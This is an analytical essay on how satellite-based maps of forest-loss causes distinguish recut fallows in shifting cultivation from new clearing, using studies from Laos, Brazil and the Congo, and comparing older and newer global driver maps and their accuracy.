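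Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels In Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, studied a related difficulty, in which new classes overlap with old ones in appearance. One test used photographs of faces showing seven expressions, with about a quarter of the expressions left out of the training data, and checked whether detectors noticed the missing ones. Detectors that had learned from the images without labels had AUROCs of 46 to 55%, no better than guessing. They had probably learned to tell one face from another, which helps little with expressions. A classifier trained on the labels reached 71%. Yang and colleagues also proved that a detector must fail when the features it has learned are statistically independent of the labels.

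Their proof covers only labels that can be read from the input itself, as a person can read an expression from a face. A single image of a felled fallow may not meet that condition. If recut fallows and new permanent fields look exactly alike in that image, any detector will give both the same spread of scores, and its AUROC for telling them apart will be 50%, however large or well trained the model is. In practice, the size of the clearing and the land around it offer some clues, and earlier images offer more.

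### Letting the system abstain

A system needs an alternative to forcing every case into a category. Designers can add a "none of the above" label or let the system leave a case unclassified, but either option helps only if the system uses it for the cases that don't fit.

*When Multiple Choices Are Correct* shows that how often models select "none of the above" depends heavily on the other choices. When the researchers filled the lists with random wrong choices, the models selected it 93 to 100% of the time. With plausible wrong choices in cases from the European Court of Human Rights, they selected it only 7 to 37% of the time.

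Tests on farm images had a similar result. *Open-weight vision-language models remain unreliable for agricultural image understanding across 372 datasets* (2025) reports that when the true class was missing and the other options were plausible, models picked a wrong class in 32 to 60% of questions. They almost never chose "I don't know". Implausible options made the models reject the list more often, but not more selectively. Fallows are likely to cause the same errors, because forest, scrub and cropland are all plausible labels for them.

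Models may fail to abstain partly because they don't act on what they detect. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models often have internal signs that a problem has no solution but still give an answer. If this is part of the reason, further training could make abstention more reliable, at least when the input contains some sign that the categories don't fit.

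Raising the confidence threshold makes the system reject more unknown cases but also more known ones, and people have to review whatever it rejects. A rejection also doesn't prove that the list of categories is incomplete. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), which tests what language models recommend in scenarios about nuclear weapons, added a "none of the above" option with space for a written answer to a random tenth of its scenarios. Models chose it in 19% of responses about escalation and 39% of those in other areas. Many of the written answers combined listed options or attached conditions to them. Human coders could match most of the answers to an option already on the list, so the count of rejections alone would have greatly exaggerated how incomplete the list was.

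### Describing cases before choosing labels

An auditor can use the same idea to check the whole label set. The auditor draws a random sample from all cases, including those the classifier labelled with high confidence, because otherwise the audit will miss the confident mistakes. People then describe each case in their own words before they see the list of labels, since people who have just read seven causes are likely to look for those seven. Someone else tries to match the descriptions to the labels and counts those that don't fit.

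The required sample size follows from a short calculation. If a share p of all cases fits no category, each random case has a chance of 1 − p of fitting one, so for n cases:

chance of drawing no misfit = (1 − p)^n

If a problem affects 2% of cases, the chance that 150 randomly chosen descriptions include no example of it is 0.98^150, or about 5%. An auditor who reads that many therefore has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one example. Rarer misfits require larger samples.

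| Share of cases that fit no category | Random cases needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A useful approximation is three divided by the share. One case is only a lead, and defining a new category takes many more.

For each annual update of the 2025 map, Sims and colleagues already interpret a new random sample of about 200 plots that contain the latest year's loss. The same sample could help detect misfits if the interpreters wrote a sentence about each plot before choosing a cause. Any given misfit that affects 2% of such plots would have about a 98% chance of appearing in the sample at least once.

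A worldwide sample can easily miss a local practice. Suppose a practice accounts for 0.1% of clearings worldwide but 30% of those in one district. A worldwide sample would need about 3,000 plots to be likely to include it, while ten plots from that district would have a 97% chance. Auditors should therefore sample separately in places where a wrong label would do the most harm.

The formula gives the chance of drawing a misfit, but the auditor must still recognise it. If auditors recognise only half the misfits they see, a true share of 2% is as hard to detect as a share of 1% would be if they recognised every one, and the chance that 150 cases reveal nothing rises from 5% to 22%. With cleared fallows, auditors might recognise almost none. Someone who sees only one image will write something like "small clearing, young trees felled", which fits the label "tree cover loss". A larger sample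 of such images won't help. The person writing the description needs earlier images of the plot or knowledge of how people farm there.

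## Correcting a label with history and surroundings

Bayes' rule shows how much a single satellite image can reveal about whether a small clearing is a recut fallow or a new field:

odds of a fallow after seeing the image = odds beforehand × (chance of such an image from a fallow / chance of such an image from a new field)

If a recut fallow and a new field would produce the same image, the fraction is 1 and the image doesn't change the odds. Suppose 90 of every 100 small clearings around an old village are recut fallows, but only 20 of every 100 along a new logging road are. The same image then has a 90% chance of showing a recut fallow near the village and a 20% chance near the road. To judge a particular clearing more accurately, a mapmaker can examine the plot's past, study the land around it more closely, or ask the people who farm there.

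### A plot's own past

Software can find a past clearing by looking for the moment when a plot's readings stop following one trend and start following another. Here are eight yearly values of the moisture index for an invented plot:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moisture index | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

One straight line through all eight values fits badly, and the squared gaps between the line and the values add up to 0.064. With one line for years 1 to 4 and another for years 5 to 8, they add up to only 0.0002. The program tries every possible dividing point, picks the one that gives the best fit, and accepts it as a break if the fit improves by more than random variation would explain. BFAST, the algorithm that Jakovac and colleagues used near Tefé, also allows for the seasonal cycle, so that it doesn't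 mistake an ordinary dry season for a clearing. The trend can also break when regrowth levels off, so the team needed a classifier to pick out the clearings.

They grouped neighbouring pixels with similar histories into 13,840 fields, leaving out land that was still old-growth forest in 2015. They found at least one clearing in 10,863 of the fields, or 78%. One clearing doesn't prove a rotation, but about a fifth of the land in those fields was cleared four or more times in 27 years, at most nine years apart on average.

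The other 2,977 fields may include fallows that farmers last cut before the record begins, very recent clearings, and clearings that the algorithm missed. The images run from 1984 to 2015, but BFAST needs enough readings on both sides of a break, so it could find clearings only between July 1987 and August 2014.

Clouds leave further gaps in the record. The 350 images average about eleven a year, and the team had to discard the cloudy pixels in each. If clouds hide a plot from the time it is burned until crops cover the ground, the drop in the index looks smaller and later than it was, or is missed entirely. The method estimated the length of fallows to within about 1.3 years, a small error for a ten-year fallow but a large one for a two-year fallow.

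Long fallows cause trouble even under clear skies. If farmers clear a plot at perfectly regular intervals, a 27-year record has these chances of catching them:

| Years from one clearing to the next | At least one clearing on record | At least two |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 100% | 35% |
| 30 | 90% | 0% |
| 40 | 68% | 0% |

The farmers who rest their land longest are the least likely to have a satellite record that proves they farm in rotation. A single clearing after many years of closed canopy could be the end of a long fallow or the first felling of an old forest.

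To tell these apart, Jakovac and colleagues classified an image from August 1984, before the first clearing they could detect. It showed old-growth forest on 73% of the land that farmers cleared at least once by 2014. Most of the rotation near Tefé was therefore less than thirty years old. The true share may be somewhat lower, because a very old fallow can look like old growth in a single image, as it did in the Garo Hills.

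### New and repeated clearings in Laos

Chen, Woodcock and colleagues (2023), in *Satellite data reveals a recent increase in shifting cultivation*, traced clearing histories across Laos using yearly maps for 1991 to 2020 made from Landsat images. Their software fits a seasonal curve to each pixel's readings and marks a disturbance when the readings depart from it. At least two interpreters checked each of 1,000 random points against the images. By this check, 80% of the area mapped as shifting cultivation was labelled correctly (user's accuracy), and the maps captured 88% of the actual shifting cultivation (producer's accuracy).

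The team estimates that shifting cultivation affected about 30% of Laos between 2000 and 2020. The Global Forest Change data show tree cover loss of any kind on only 17% of the country in that period. The gap is probably due partly to fallows too young to count as tree cover and partly to clearings missing from the data.

Chen and colleagues call a clearing new if they found no earlier one on the same land. They began this analysis in 2001 because they had too little history to tell new land from old in the 1990s. They could still look back only about ten years from 2001, compared with nearly thirty from 2020. A farmer who recut a fifteen-year fallow in 2003 would therefore seem to be opening new land, while one who did so in 2018 would not.

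New clearing fell from 1.20 million hectares in 2001–2005 to 0.71 million in 2011–2015. Some of that decline may be due to the lengthening record, because a longer record makes fewer clearings look new. The same effect can't explain the rise to 1.04 million hectares in 2016–2020, so the rise is the more secure finding.

The team also found that fallows averaged 6.5 years and were getting shorter. They measured this at 196 points where farmers had cleared the land at least twice, so the longest fallows had little chance of being included. The end of the record could also exaggerate the trend. A fallow that began in 2012 has a known length only if someone recut it by 2020, so recent fallows with a known length are bound to be short. Jakovac and colleagues handled this problem with survival analysis, a method from medical statistics that also uses the fallows still standing when the record ends.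 Before 2001, a fallow near Tefé had a 75% chance of reaching six years uncut, and afterwards it had a 62% chance.

To estimate carbon, Chen and colleagues combined their maps with laser measurements from space. In Laos, a fallow holds about 77 tonnes of plant matter per hectare above ground after ten years, around half of the 152 tonnes in intact forest. They then added up what clearing released and what regrowth took in. Over the four five-year periods from 2001 to 2020, their figures come to:

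| Source or sink | Million tonnes of carbon |
|---|---|
| Released by clearing intact forest for shifting cultivation | 285 |
| Released by recutting fallows | 37 |
| Taken up by regrowth | −148 |
| Net release | 174 |

Clearing intact forest accounts for 89% of gross emissions, which total 322 million tonnes before subtracting regrowth. That share is probably somewhat too high, for two reasons. The team compared the land only at the start and end of each five-year period, so if farmers recut a fallow in 2017 and were resting it again by 2020, the loss lowers the uptake figure instead of counting as an emission. The team also counted any long fallow it mistook for intact forest at the full intact-forest rate. These errors would have to be enormous for intact forest clearing not to be the largest source.

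Recutting a fallow and clearing old forest therefore affect the climate very differently, even when the same family does both for the same crop. A monitor that classified all shifting cultivation as "temporary loss" would correctly remove the fallows from its deforestation total, but it would also remove about 3.8 million hectares of apparently new clearing, or 16% of Laos.

### The land around a clearing

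In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, farmland follows the roads and rivers in a patchwork that researchers call the rural complex. Mongabay's *Maps tease apart complex relationship between agriculture and deforestation in DRC* (2018) reports that about a tenth of this patchwork is active fields, a quarter is fallow, more than a third is secondary forest and 11% is still primary forest. A clearing within the patchwork is more likely to be a recut fallow than a clearing surrounded by untouched forest is.

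In *Forest cover dynamics of shifting cultivation in the Democratic Republic of Congo*, Molinario, Hansen and Potapov (2015) turned this idea into a set of mapping rules. They argue that software can't map the rural complex by classifying one pixel at a time, because the complex is defined by how its pixels are arranged. They started from a Landsat-based map that, unlike the Global Forest Change data, separates primary from secondary forest. They counted secondary forest and open land as a sign of farming if forest loss had been recorded within 300 metres.

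The team then sorted the primary forest by its position. They counted patches completely enclosed by farmland, and a 240-metre strip along the farmland's edge, as part of the rural complex. They put isolated clearings deep in the forest, and the forest immediately around them, in a separate class, unless together they formed a large enough area near the complex.

Once the map exists, anyone can lay the loss record over it. *New Map Helps Distinguish Between Cyclical Farming and Deforestation* (De Araujo Barbosa, Maschler and colleagues, 2018) reports that 63% of the country's tree cover loss from 2000 to 2015 fell inside the complex as it stood in 2000, and that expansion into forest accounted for 13%. *Contextualizing Landscape-Scale Forest Cover Loss in the Democratic Republic of Congo* (Molinario, Hansen and colleagues, 2020), which covers only the humid forest block, reports 81% of loss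 inside the complex, 16% from expansion and 3% from isolated clearings. The two sets of figures agree if a little over a fifth of the national loss happened outside that block.

The share of loss inside the complex also depends on when the boundary was drawn. In their earlier paper, Molinario and colleagues redrew the boundary for 2005 and 2010 and found 86% of the loss inside it. If the boundary moves outwards with the farms, land that farmers took from the forest in one period counts as established farmland in the next, so the share of loss inside can stay high however fast the forest shrinks. The complex grew by about 1% a year between 2000 and 2010, adding 2.8 million hectares. Much of that was forest near new clearings rather than cleared land.

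De Araujo Barbosa and colleagues interpret the 63% as farming on land already in rotation rather than expansion into forest. The map doesn't fully support this interpretation, because the complex includes those enclosed patches and edges of primary forest. The 2020 paper estimates that 76% of the complex is in the farming cycle and 11% is primary forest. If farmers cleared the two in proportion to their area, primary forest would make up 11/87, or about 13%, of the loss inside the complex. That would be about 8% of the country's total loss, on top of the 13% from expansion.

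The real figure could be lower, since farmers generally prefer to clear mature secondary forest. Its trees are easier to fell than those of primary forest, and its soil holds fewer weed seeds than the soil of a young fallow. But farmers also clear primary forest to claim land.

Surroundings can also reveal influences that the clearing itself doesn't show. For the 2020 paper, analysts examined high-resolution images of places where the complex had expanded, and noted what lay within five kilometres. Mines, plantations and logging directly caused less than 1% of the clearing, but about 12% of the forest loss in the expansion areas was within five kilometres of one of them. Molinario and colleagues suggest that these operations draw in workers and their families, who then clear fields to feed themselves. Proximity can't prove this, because roads attract both companies and farmers. The analysts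 also couldn't tell charcoal burning or small-scale logging from farming, and they didn't check any of the sites on the ground.

The same rules give different results across the border in the Republic of the Congo. There, 35% of the loss from 2000 to 2015 was inside the rural complex and 25% was inside forests, where industrial logging is more common. A clearing's location is good evidence of its cause only where each kind of place has one dominant cause.

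Heinimann and colleagues also relied on surroundings for their global survey, but they judged them by eye. They identified shifting cultivation only where small clearings from different years were scattered across a landscape and sharper images showed plots at several stages of regrowth. A cluster of clearings in the loss record for northern Laos failed the second test because it turned out to be young rubber, with no fallows around it.

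They warn that tree plantations of mixed ages can resemble the pattern, as they did in Vietnam and southern China. To test their results, they divided each of 328 cells into 10,000 smaller ones and examined these one by one. The test largely confirmed their original estimates, with an overall accuracy of 88%. However, it used mostly the same images as the survey, so a plantation mistaken for fallow the first time could be mistaken for it again. A mapmaker can use the label for a one-degree cell to judge what to expect there, but not to classify a single clearing.

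### What farmers report

Researchers can ask farmers what stood on their plots before they cleared them. Mangaza, Batsi and colleagues (2026) did this in Tshopo, the largest province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, for *Dynamics and determinants of forest cover changes in the inner Congo basin*. Satellite data showed that undisturbed forest had shrunk from 98.1% of the province in 1990 to 88.4% in 2023. The data don't identify causes, so in 2022 the team interviewed 850 farming households in 50 villages along the six main roads out of Kisangani, the provincial capital.

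The households described 1,176 fields of food crops, most of them on former fallow and only 11% on land cleared from mature forest. Fallows lasted four years on average. Within 100 kilometres of the city, farmers typically rested their land for one or two years, while some in more remote villages waited more than ten.

These answers are hard to reconcile with another estimate from the Congo maps. Molinario and colleagues divided the land available in the rural complex by the amount farmers clear each year, and calculated that farmers would take about 18 years to use all of it once. This assumes they use all the land equally. If they keep returning to plots near the village and leave distant ones alone, the landscape can average 18 years between clearings while most fields get only four. The two studies also cover different areas and years, so part of the difference may be real.

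The interviews also showed what farmers planted. Of the 174 plantations of oil palm, cocoa and coffee in the survey, about 14 (8%) were on land cleared from mature forest. These covered 219 hectares, more than the 130 hectares of all the food fields on such land. Four investors owned nearly half of the total plantation area. A map that labels every clearing "small-scale agriculture" puts them in the same category as a family growing cassava.

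The survey is less reliable as a measure of how much forest the province loses. Mangaza and colleagues added the 130 and 219 hectares together, doubled the sum because there are two cropping seasons a year, and scaled it up to 238,000 farming households, which gave a loss of 195,000 hectares of mature forest a year. The satellite estimate was about 94,000 hectares a year between 2010 and 2020. The team describes its figure as a rough order of magnitude, but it is probably too high because it counts cocoa plantations twice every year. A plantation occupies the same land for decades, so its area should count only once, in the year of planting.

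Without the plantations, the estimate falls to 73,000 hectares, which is compatible with the satellite record. Even this may be too high, because all the villages were within 150 kilometres of Kisangani, where pressure on the forest is greatest. The interviews are therefore much better evidence of how farmers use a clearing than of how many clearings there are.

Laos has yearly maps but no comparable survey. Alan Ziegler, a researcher in Thailand who was not involved in the Lao study, told Mongabay that "one really needs to be on the ground" to know what kind of farming is taking place. He cited Nan province in northern Thailand, where satellite data seemed to show shifting cultivation spreading through the hills. Researchers found that much of this apparent spread was maize and rubber grown for regional and international markets. Chen and colleagues also say that finding out why clearing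 rose in Laos after 2015 will require fieldwork.

### Exempting land that farmers have used before

A regulator could use the Congo maps to ignore any clearing inside the rural complex. This would keep a great many farmers from being wrongly flagged, with almost no extra work. But it would exempt all clearing in that area, even though very different kinds of clearing can happen there.

| Event inside the boundary | Location-based exemption | What the plot's image history shows | What the farmer could add |
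|---|---|---|---|
| Recutting a ten-year fallow | Ignored | An earlier clearing and ten years of regrowth | Who farmed it last |
| Recutting a two-year fallow | Ignored | An earlier clearing and little regrowth | Why the rest was so short |
| Felling an enclosed patch of old forest | Ignored | No earlier clearing | Whether anyone farmed it before the record began |
| Recutting a fallow to plant cocoa | Ignored | An earlier clearing, then trees that stay | What the trees are |

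A rule that exempts a plot only if its own history shows an earlier clearing would catch the old forest in the third row. It would also flag some very long fallows, for the reason given in the table of clearing intervals, and would still exempt the short fallow and the cocoa.

Data from Tefé show how such a rule could mislead over time. Between 1987 and 2014, the area of old growth that farmers cleared fell by an average of 17 hectares a year, while the total area they cleared rose by 19 hectares a year. A monitor that counted only first clearings would have shown nearly three decades of improvement. Over the same period, the share of fallows that lasted ten years or more dropped from 28% to 18%.

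Knowing that farmers used a plot before is no evidence that they can go on using it as they do now. A good image history provides the length of the fallow, but clearing dates alone don't show whether the forest or the soil has recovered, so someone still has to decide how long is long enough. Lao government reports have treated land as recovered after seven years without clearing. Chen and colleagues found that land left for at least that long held only about 60% as much plant matter as intact forest. That land may still be ready for another crop of rice, since soil can recover before the forest does.

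Earlier farming doesn't establish whether a clearing is lawful either. Between 2000 and 2010, the rural complex expanded inside several of the Democratic Republic of the Congo's protected areas, by 45% in the Bombolumene Hunting Reserve. Some farmers there may have worked the land before it became a reserve, and others may have arrived recently. The map shows both groups' fields in the same colour, and even a long image history shows only when someone cleared the land, not who did it or what rights they had.

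The maps can still protect people whose land rights are unrecorded. De Araujo Barbosa and colleagues suggest using them to identify land that communities probably farm, before a government allocates it to someone else. If a map shows a rural complex on land listed as empty, officials have a reason to visit the villages first, however long their fallows are.

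## Adding or redrawing a category

Knowing a plot's history helps a map's readers only if the map has a label that reflects it. Global maps of the causes of forest loss have had a label for shifting cultivation since at least 2018, and mapmakers later narrowed it. After that change, the share of African forest loss under the label fell from 95% to 39%, although both figures cover the same recorded clearings.

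### One label for nearly all small farms

In *Classifying drivers of global forest loss*, Curtis, Slay and colleagues (2018) divided the world into cells about 10 kilometres across and labelled each with its main cause of forest loss from 2001 to 2015. The five categories were commodity-driven deforestation, shifting agriculture, forestry, wildfire and urbanisation. Shifting agriculture accounted for 24% of the world's forest loss.

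The shifting agriculture label covered more than its name suggests. Global Forest Watch described it as "temporary loss or permanent deforestation" caused by small and medium-scale farming. It would cover both a family recutting a ten-year fallow and a family permanently replacing forest with cocoa. Yet Curtis and colleagues wrote that land outside the commodity class had kept the same use for 15 years. This is true of a stable rotation, but not of the permanent deforestation also included in the description.

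In *When a Tree Falls, Is It Deforestation?*, Global Forest Watch cautioned that permanence was harder to judge for shifting agriculture than for commodity farming. Other summaries were easier to misread. The World Resources Institute's *Agriculture Drove Recent Record-Breaking Tree Cover Loss* attributed 94% of Africa's loss to "smaller scale shifting agriculture". Doggart (2020) cites the map as linking 93 to 94% of Tanzania's loss between 2010 and 2015 to shifting cultivation, a term that normally implies regrowth. Readers who took the label to mean temporary clearing would have concluded that Africa was losing almost no forest permanently. On the older map, updated to 2022, commodity farming, mining and towns together account for only 1.6% of the continent's loss.

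*New Data on GFW Provides the Most Detailed Look Yet* (Stanimirova, Sims and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of what the "shifting agriculture" label hid. Around Kumasi in Ghana, the older map showed shifting agriculture and urban growth where a newer one shows mines, small cocoa farms and urban growth. In one district of the Republic of the Congo, the label covered selective logging, fires and land flooded for hydropower. On the older map, Ghanaian cocoa farms therefore looked temporary, and losses caused by loggers and a dam looked like the work of Congolese farmers.

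### How the newer map works

Sims and colleagues at the World Resources Institute, Google DeepMind and elsewhere made the newer map. Its cells are about a kilometre across, so roughly a hundred fit into one old cell. The team left out cells where recorded loss covered less than 0.5% of the land.

The team trained a neural network on 6,955 of the remaining cells, which nine analysts had labelled by eye and two senior analysts had reviewed.

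For each example, the network received a stack of grids, each 112 pixels on a side. Some held Landsat images from around 2000 and 2022, summer images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites for 2018, 2020 and 2022, and the year of any recorded loss. Others gave population, slope, fires, known mines, and the probability that each spot was under crops, grass or scrub. The network also received the plot's latitude, longitude and region.

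The network is a residual network, a common design for recognising images. It passes the grids through blocks of layers that pick out patterns such as edges and textures. Each block works out a correction and adds it to what came in:

output of a block = x + F(x)

Here x is the input and F(x) is the correction that the block has learned. Keeping the input makes a network with many layers easier to train. Training adjusts about 12.8 million numbers inside the blocks until the network's predictions match the analysts' labels as closely as possible. The team trained many versions, each time holding back a fifth of the examples to check the result, and combined the best versions.

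The team picked the 3,574 test plots separately, at random within each combination of region and mapped cause.

The analysts could follow a plot's readings through the years, but the network received only a few snapshots and the date of the first recorded loss. It therefore has to recognise a rotation largely by its layout, as patches that farmers cleared in different years and that have partly regrown. Location is another clue, because shifting cultivation is common in the training plots for some regions and absent from those for Europe. Using location usually improves the guess, for the same reason that a clearing near an old Congolese village is probably a recut fallow, but it also makes the network more likely to give an unusual farm its neighbours' label.

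### Where the two farming categories meet

Sims and colleagues split small farms between shifting cultivation and permanent agriculture, which also covers tree crops and pasture. The two definitions overlap because permanent agriculture "may include a fallow period", and neither definition gives the number of fallow years that separates the two categories.

A later data release by Sims and colleagues adds that farming counts as permanent if there is "visible evidence" that it persists and if it is not part of a temporary cycle. This helps an analyst classify a clearing from 2005, because the analyst can see what happened next, but not one from last year, when a new permanent field and a recut fallow may look the same.

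Tyukavina and colleagues did set a minimum fallow length for their 2018 sample. They count land as shifting cultivation if trees grow back between clearings and the fallow lasts at least four years, even where farmers never give up the land. The table shows how the two sets of rules would treat some invented cases.

| What follows the clearing | Newer 1 km map | Tyukavina and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
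| Crops every year | Permanent agriculture | Conversion to cropland |
| One year of crops, two of fallow | Either farming category | Conversion to cropland |
| Two years of crops, six of fallow | Probably shifting cultivation | Shifting cultivation |
| Rubber in place of natural forest | Permanent agriculture | Conversion to a tree plantation |
| New oil palms in place of old ones | Permanent agriculture | Plantation management, a temporary loss |

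### Smaller cells or a narrower definition?

To compare the two global maps, Sims and colleagues laid both over the same record of tree cover loss for 2001 to 2022. These are the resulting shares of loss:

| Region | Shifting cultivation, older map | Shifting cultivation, newer map | Permanent agriculture, mining and energy, older map | The same, newer map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 94.9% | 38.9% | 1.0% | 53.6% |
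| Latin America | 42.8% | 3.2% | 41.0% | 74.5% |
| Southeast Asia | 3.3% | 14.8% | 87.3% | 67.5% |
| World | 24.8% | 8.5% | 20.6% | 35.2% |

Cell size alone can change these shares a lot. Suppose a 10-kilometre cell contains 60 small cells of shifting cultivation and 40 of permanent farms, with equal loss in each small cell. The older map would label all the loss as shifting cultivation, while the newer one would label 60% of it that way. If the proportions were reversed, the older map would show no shifting cultivation and the newer one 40%.

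The second case probably explains Southeast Asia, where plantations dominate many large cells and hide the rotations between them. The rise from 3% to 15% must come from smaller cells or from errors on one of the maps, because the narrower definition can only remove land from the category.

In Latin America, smaller cells can't explain the whole fall. If the main cause in each old cell accounted for more than half of that cell's loss, and the older map was correct by its own definitions, small farming caused at least 21% of the region's loss. The newer map shows 3.2%. Its analysts noted a secondary cause in 22% of their training plots. Even if that cause was always shifting cultivation, and always made up almost half the loss, it would add only 11 percentage points, for a total of about 14%. This limit is rough because the 22% is a worldwide figure, but the remaining gap suggests a changed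 definition or mistakes.

The same arithmetic is inconclusive for Africa. The older map implies at least 47% there, and the newer one allows up to 50%, so cell size could explain the change. Sims and colleagues attribute it mainly to the definition, because the older class included many kinds of small farm that they count as permanent. Merging the newer labels into 10-kilometre cells and comparing the maps again would test this directly. Any remaining difference would come from the definitions or from errors.

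These comparisons come from the 2024 preprint. Mongabay India's *Satellite data and AI identify deforestation drivers* (2025) gives figures for the published study that match the preprint for the world and for Asia. But in the 2026 data release, the World Resources Institute attributes 50% of African loss between 2001 and 2025 to shifting cultivation and 42% to permanent agriculture, which reverses the preprint's order.

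Three more years of clearing alone can hardly explain the rise in the share from 39% to 50%. Those years would have to contain 18% of all the loss since 2001, with every hectare due to shifting cultivation. Most of the change must therefore come from revised labels, the retrained network or different rules for counting. In Evidensia's *Mapping the drivers of forest loss*, Sims explains that the statistics for 2001 to 2024 use a canopy threshold of 30%. The preprint mentions no such threshold. If the 2026 figures use it too, they leave out open woodland, and Sims and colleagues found permanent small farms spreading in Africa's dry forests.

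Both releases still suggest that the older map's 95% is far too high as a measure of temporary clearing, but neither establishes which kind of farming clears more of Africa's forest.

### How accurate is the new category?

The newer map matched the test labels 90.5% of the time worldwide. It matched them least often in Africa (87.4%) and Southeast Asia (82.8%), the regions where shifting cultivation causes the largest share of loss.

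Stanimirova and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 89%, plus or minus three points, for the older map and 91%, plus or minus one, for the newer map. In Africa, the newer map is no more accurate than the older one. The change of categories could still be an improvement there, because a broad category is easier to assign correctly. If small farming of every kind really caused 95% of African forest loss, a map that gave the whole continent that one label would be 95% accurate, but readers would learn almost nothing from it.

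Sims and colleagues report the best results for permanent agriculture, forest management and wildfire, with user's and producer's accuracies above 90%. Shifting cultivation was not in this group, and the regional totals give a rough idea of how much lower its accuracy could be. In Africa, the map misclassified 12.6% of the loss and labeled 38.9% as shifting cultivation. The category's user's accuracy would still be about 68% if every error were a false label of shifting cultivation, and its producer's accuracy would be about 76% if every error were a missed case. The true figures are probably higher, since errors of both kinds occur and some involve other causes.

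In Southeast Asia, the map attributes 14.8% of loss to shifting cultivation, while the test plots suggest 11.1%. Even if the map included every real case, a quarter of what it labels shifting cultivation would be something else, so its user's accuracy would be at most 75%. The 11.1% estimate has a margin of four percentage points either way, so the actual limit could be quite different.

### When the correction goes too far

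Tyukavina and colleagues compared the newer map with their 2018 sample and found that the map overstates conversion to long-term agriculture in Africa. In West Africa, a square kilometre often contains both fallows and small plantations. Because the map gives 24 years of clearing one label, it doesn't show that farmers are recutting the same plots. It also has no waiting period after the latest losses, so it can mistake a recut fallow for a new permanent field.

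In South and Southeast Asia, Tyukavina and colleagues found that the map counts the replanting of old oil palms as permanent agriculture, although growers have converted no new forest. The two studies agree closely in Latin America, where most clearing is a one-way change from trees to pasture or crops.

Part of the African disagreement comes from the four-year rule, which classes as shifting cultivation some farms that Sims and colleagues could reasonably call permanent. The check also isn't entirely independent, since Nancy Harris of the World Resources Institute is a co-author of both studies and of the older map. But the objection to using one label for 24 years doesn't depend on how anyone separates shifting cultivation from permanent farming.

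The change of categories replaced one error with its opposite. The older map could show a permanent cocoa farm as temporary clearing, so an importer who ignored everything under the old label would have let through cocoa from newly cleared forest. The newer map can show a recut fallow as permanent conversion, so an importer who rejected everything under "permanent agriculture" would drop some farmers who had only returned to their own fallows.

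Even the narrower category includes clearing that few people would call harmless. The World Resources Institute attributes 83% of forest loss in the Democratic Republic of the Congo since 2001, or 18 million hectares, to shifting cultivation. Of this, 6.9 million hectares were in primary forest that had not been part of the farming cycle. In its global total, the institute nonetheless counts shifting cultivation as a cause of mostly temporary loss. On that basis, at most 17% of the country's loss is permanent. If the institute also counted the clearing of primary forest as permanent, the figure could be as high as 49%.

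The institute does point out the primary forest separately, and trees may return to some of it, but a user who filters out "temporary" causes would never see it. A label that people treat as harmless needs checking at least as often as one that triggers an inquiry, because nobody inspects the cases it covers and farmers have no reason to complain about them.

### Commercial clearing in the Congo

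Some of the clearing under shifting cultivation has a commercial cause. Some shifting cultivators grow cash crops. Goldman and Molinario (2020), in *Commodity Driven Tree Cover Loss in Congo May Be 10 Times Higher*, argue that workers at mines, plantations and logging sites also clear forest to grow food and build homes. Most reports attribute under 1% of tree cover loss in the Democratic Republic of the Congo to commodities, but Goldman and Molinario suggest that this figure leaves out most of the companies' effect.

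The "ten times" comes from *Contextualizing Landscape-Scale Forest Cover Loss in the Democratic Republic of Congo*, the study of what lay within five kilometres of new clearings. It found commercial operations that close to 11.5% of the area where farmland had expanded and 8.8% of the area of isolated clearings. But expansion made up only 16% of all loss in the humid forest, and isolated clearings 3%. As a share of all loss, the result is much smaller:

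0.16 × 11.5% + 0.03 × 8.8% ≈ 2.1%

This is at least double the usual estimate but far less than ten times it. It would reach ten times only if about the same share of clearing in established farmland, where the other 81% of loss occurred, were near such operations, which the study didn't measure.

Even the 2.1% measures only nearness to commercial operations. The study also had no usable images for 45% of its sample points in the expansion areas and 56% of those in isolated clearings. The gaps looked random on a map, but good images were more common near roads and larger settlements. If companies also favour those places, the 2.1% is probably too high.

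The argument about workers' families is still plausible, and redrawing the farming categories would not settle it. A miner's cassava field that later returns to fallow is shifting cultivation by any definition. To record the mine's influence as well, mapmakers would need a second entry for what drew people to the area, separate from the one for how they used the land.

### What a revision costs

The most visible drawback is a break in the record. Global Forest Watch used to chart the older map's causes with a bar for each year. When it switched to the newer map, it replaced the bars with a single total, because each cell has one cause for the whole period. Someone who had followed the yearly figures for shifting cultivation couldn't continue the series.

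Multiplying the old African figures by 39/95, or 0.41, to join the two records gives a reasonable total for the years when both maps exist, but it assumes that the mix of temporary and permanent farms never changed. If permanent farms were spreading, the correct factor would have fallen from year to year, and a constant factor would hide that trend.

Changing a definition also means reviewing the labelled examples. The team labelled more than 11,000 plots for the newer map, including those used for testing and those it discarded. Each yearly update repeats this work on a smaller scale. Analysts review the training plots where most of the loss is from the latest year and add about 200 new ones. The team then retrains the network and redraws the map for the whole period, so a clearing from 2005 can be assigned a different cause in next year's release.

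Comparing releases is risky for the same reason. The World Resources Institute's *One-Third of Forest Lost This Century Is Likely Gone for Good* (2025) attributed 73% of Latin American loss to permanent agriculture, and the figure a year later was 72%. The drop is not evidence that farms were expanding more slowly.

Finer categories don't remove the problem of mixed cells. Suppose farmers in one square kilometre recut 30 hectares of fallow between 2001 and 2018, and an investor clears 20 hectares of old forest there for cocoa in 2022. Shifting cultivation caused 60% of the loss, so the map attributes all 50 hectares to it. An importer checking for deforestation since the EU's 2020 cut-off would find the 20 hectares cleared for cocoa labelled as shifting cultivation. Stanimirova and colleagues acknowledge that such checks need yearly data and plan to map causes in smaller cells and over shorter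 periods.

Indian researchers raised a similar objection with Mongabay India. Dhanapal Govindarajulu of the University of Manchester said that maps like this usually miss clearings of one or two hectares. But a clearing of little more than half a hectare can put a cell on the map if the loss data include it. The greater risk is that the map will label the clearing with whatever caused most of the loss around it.

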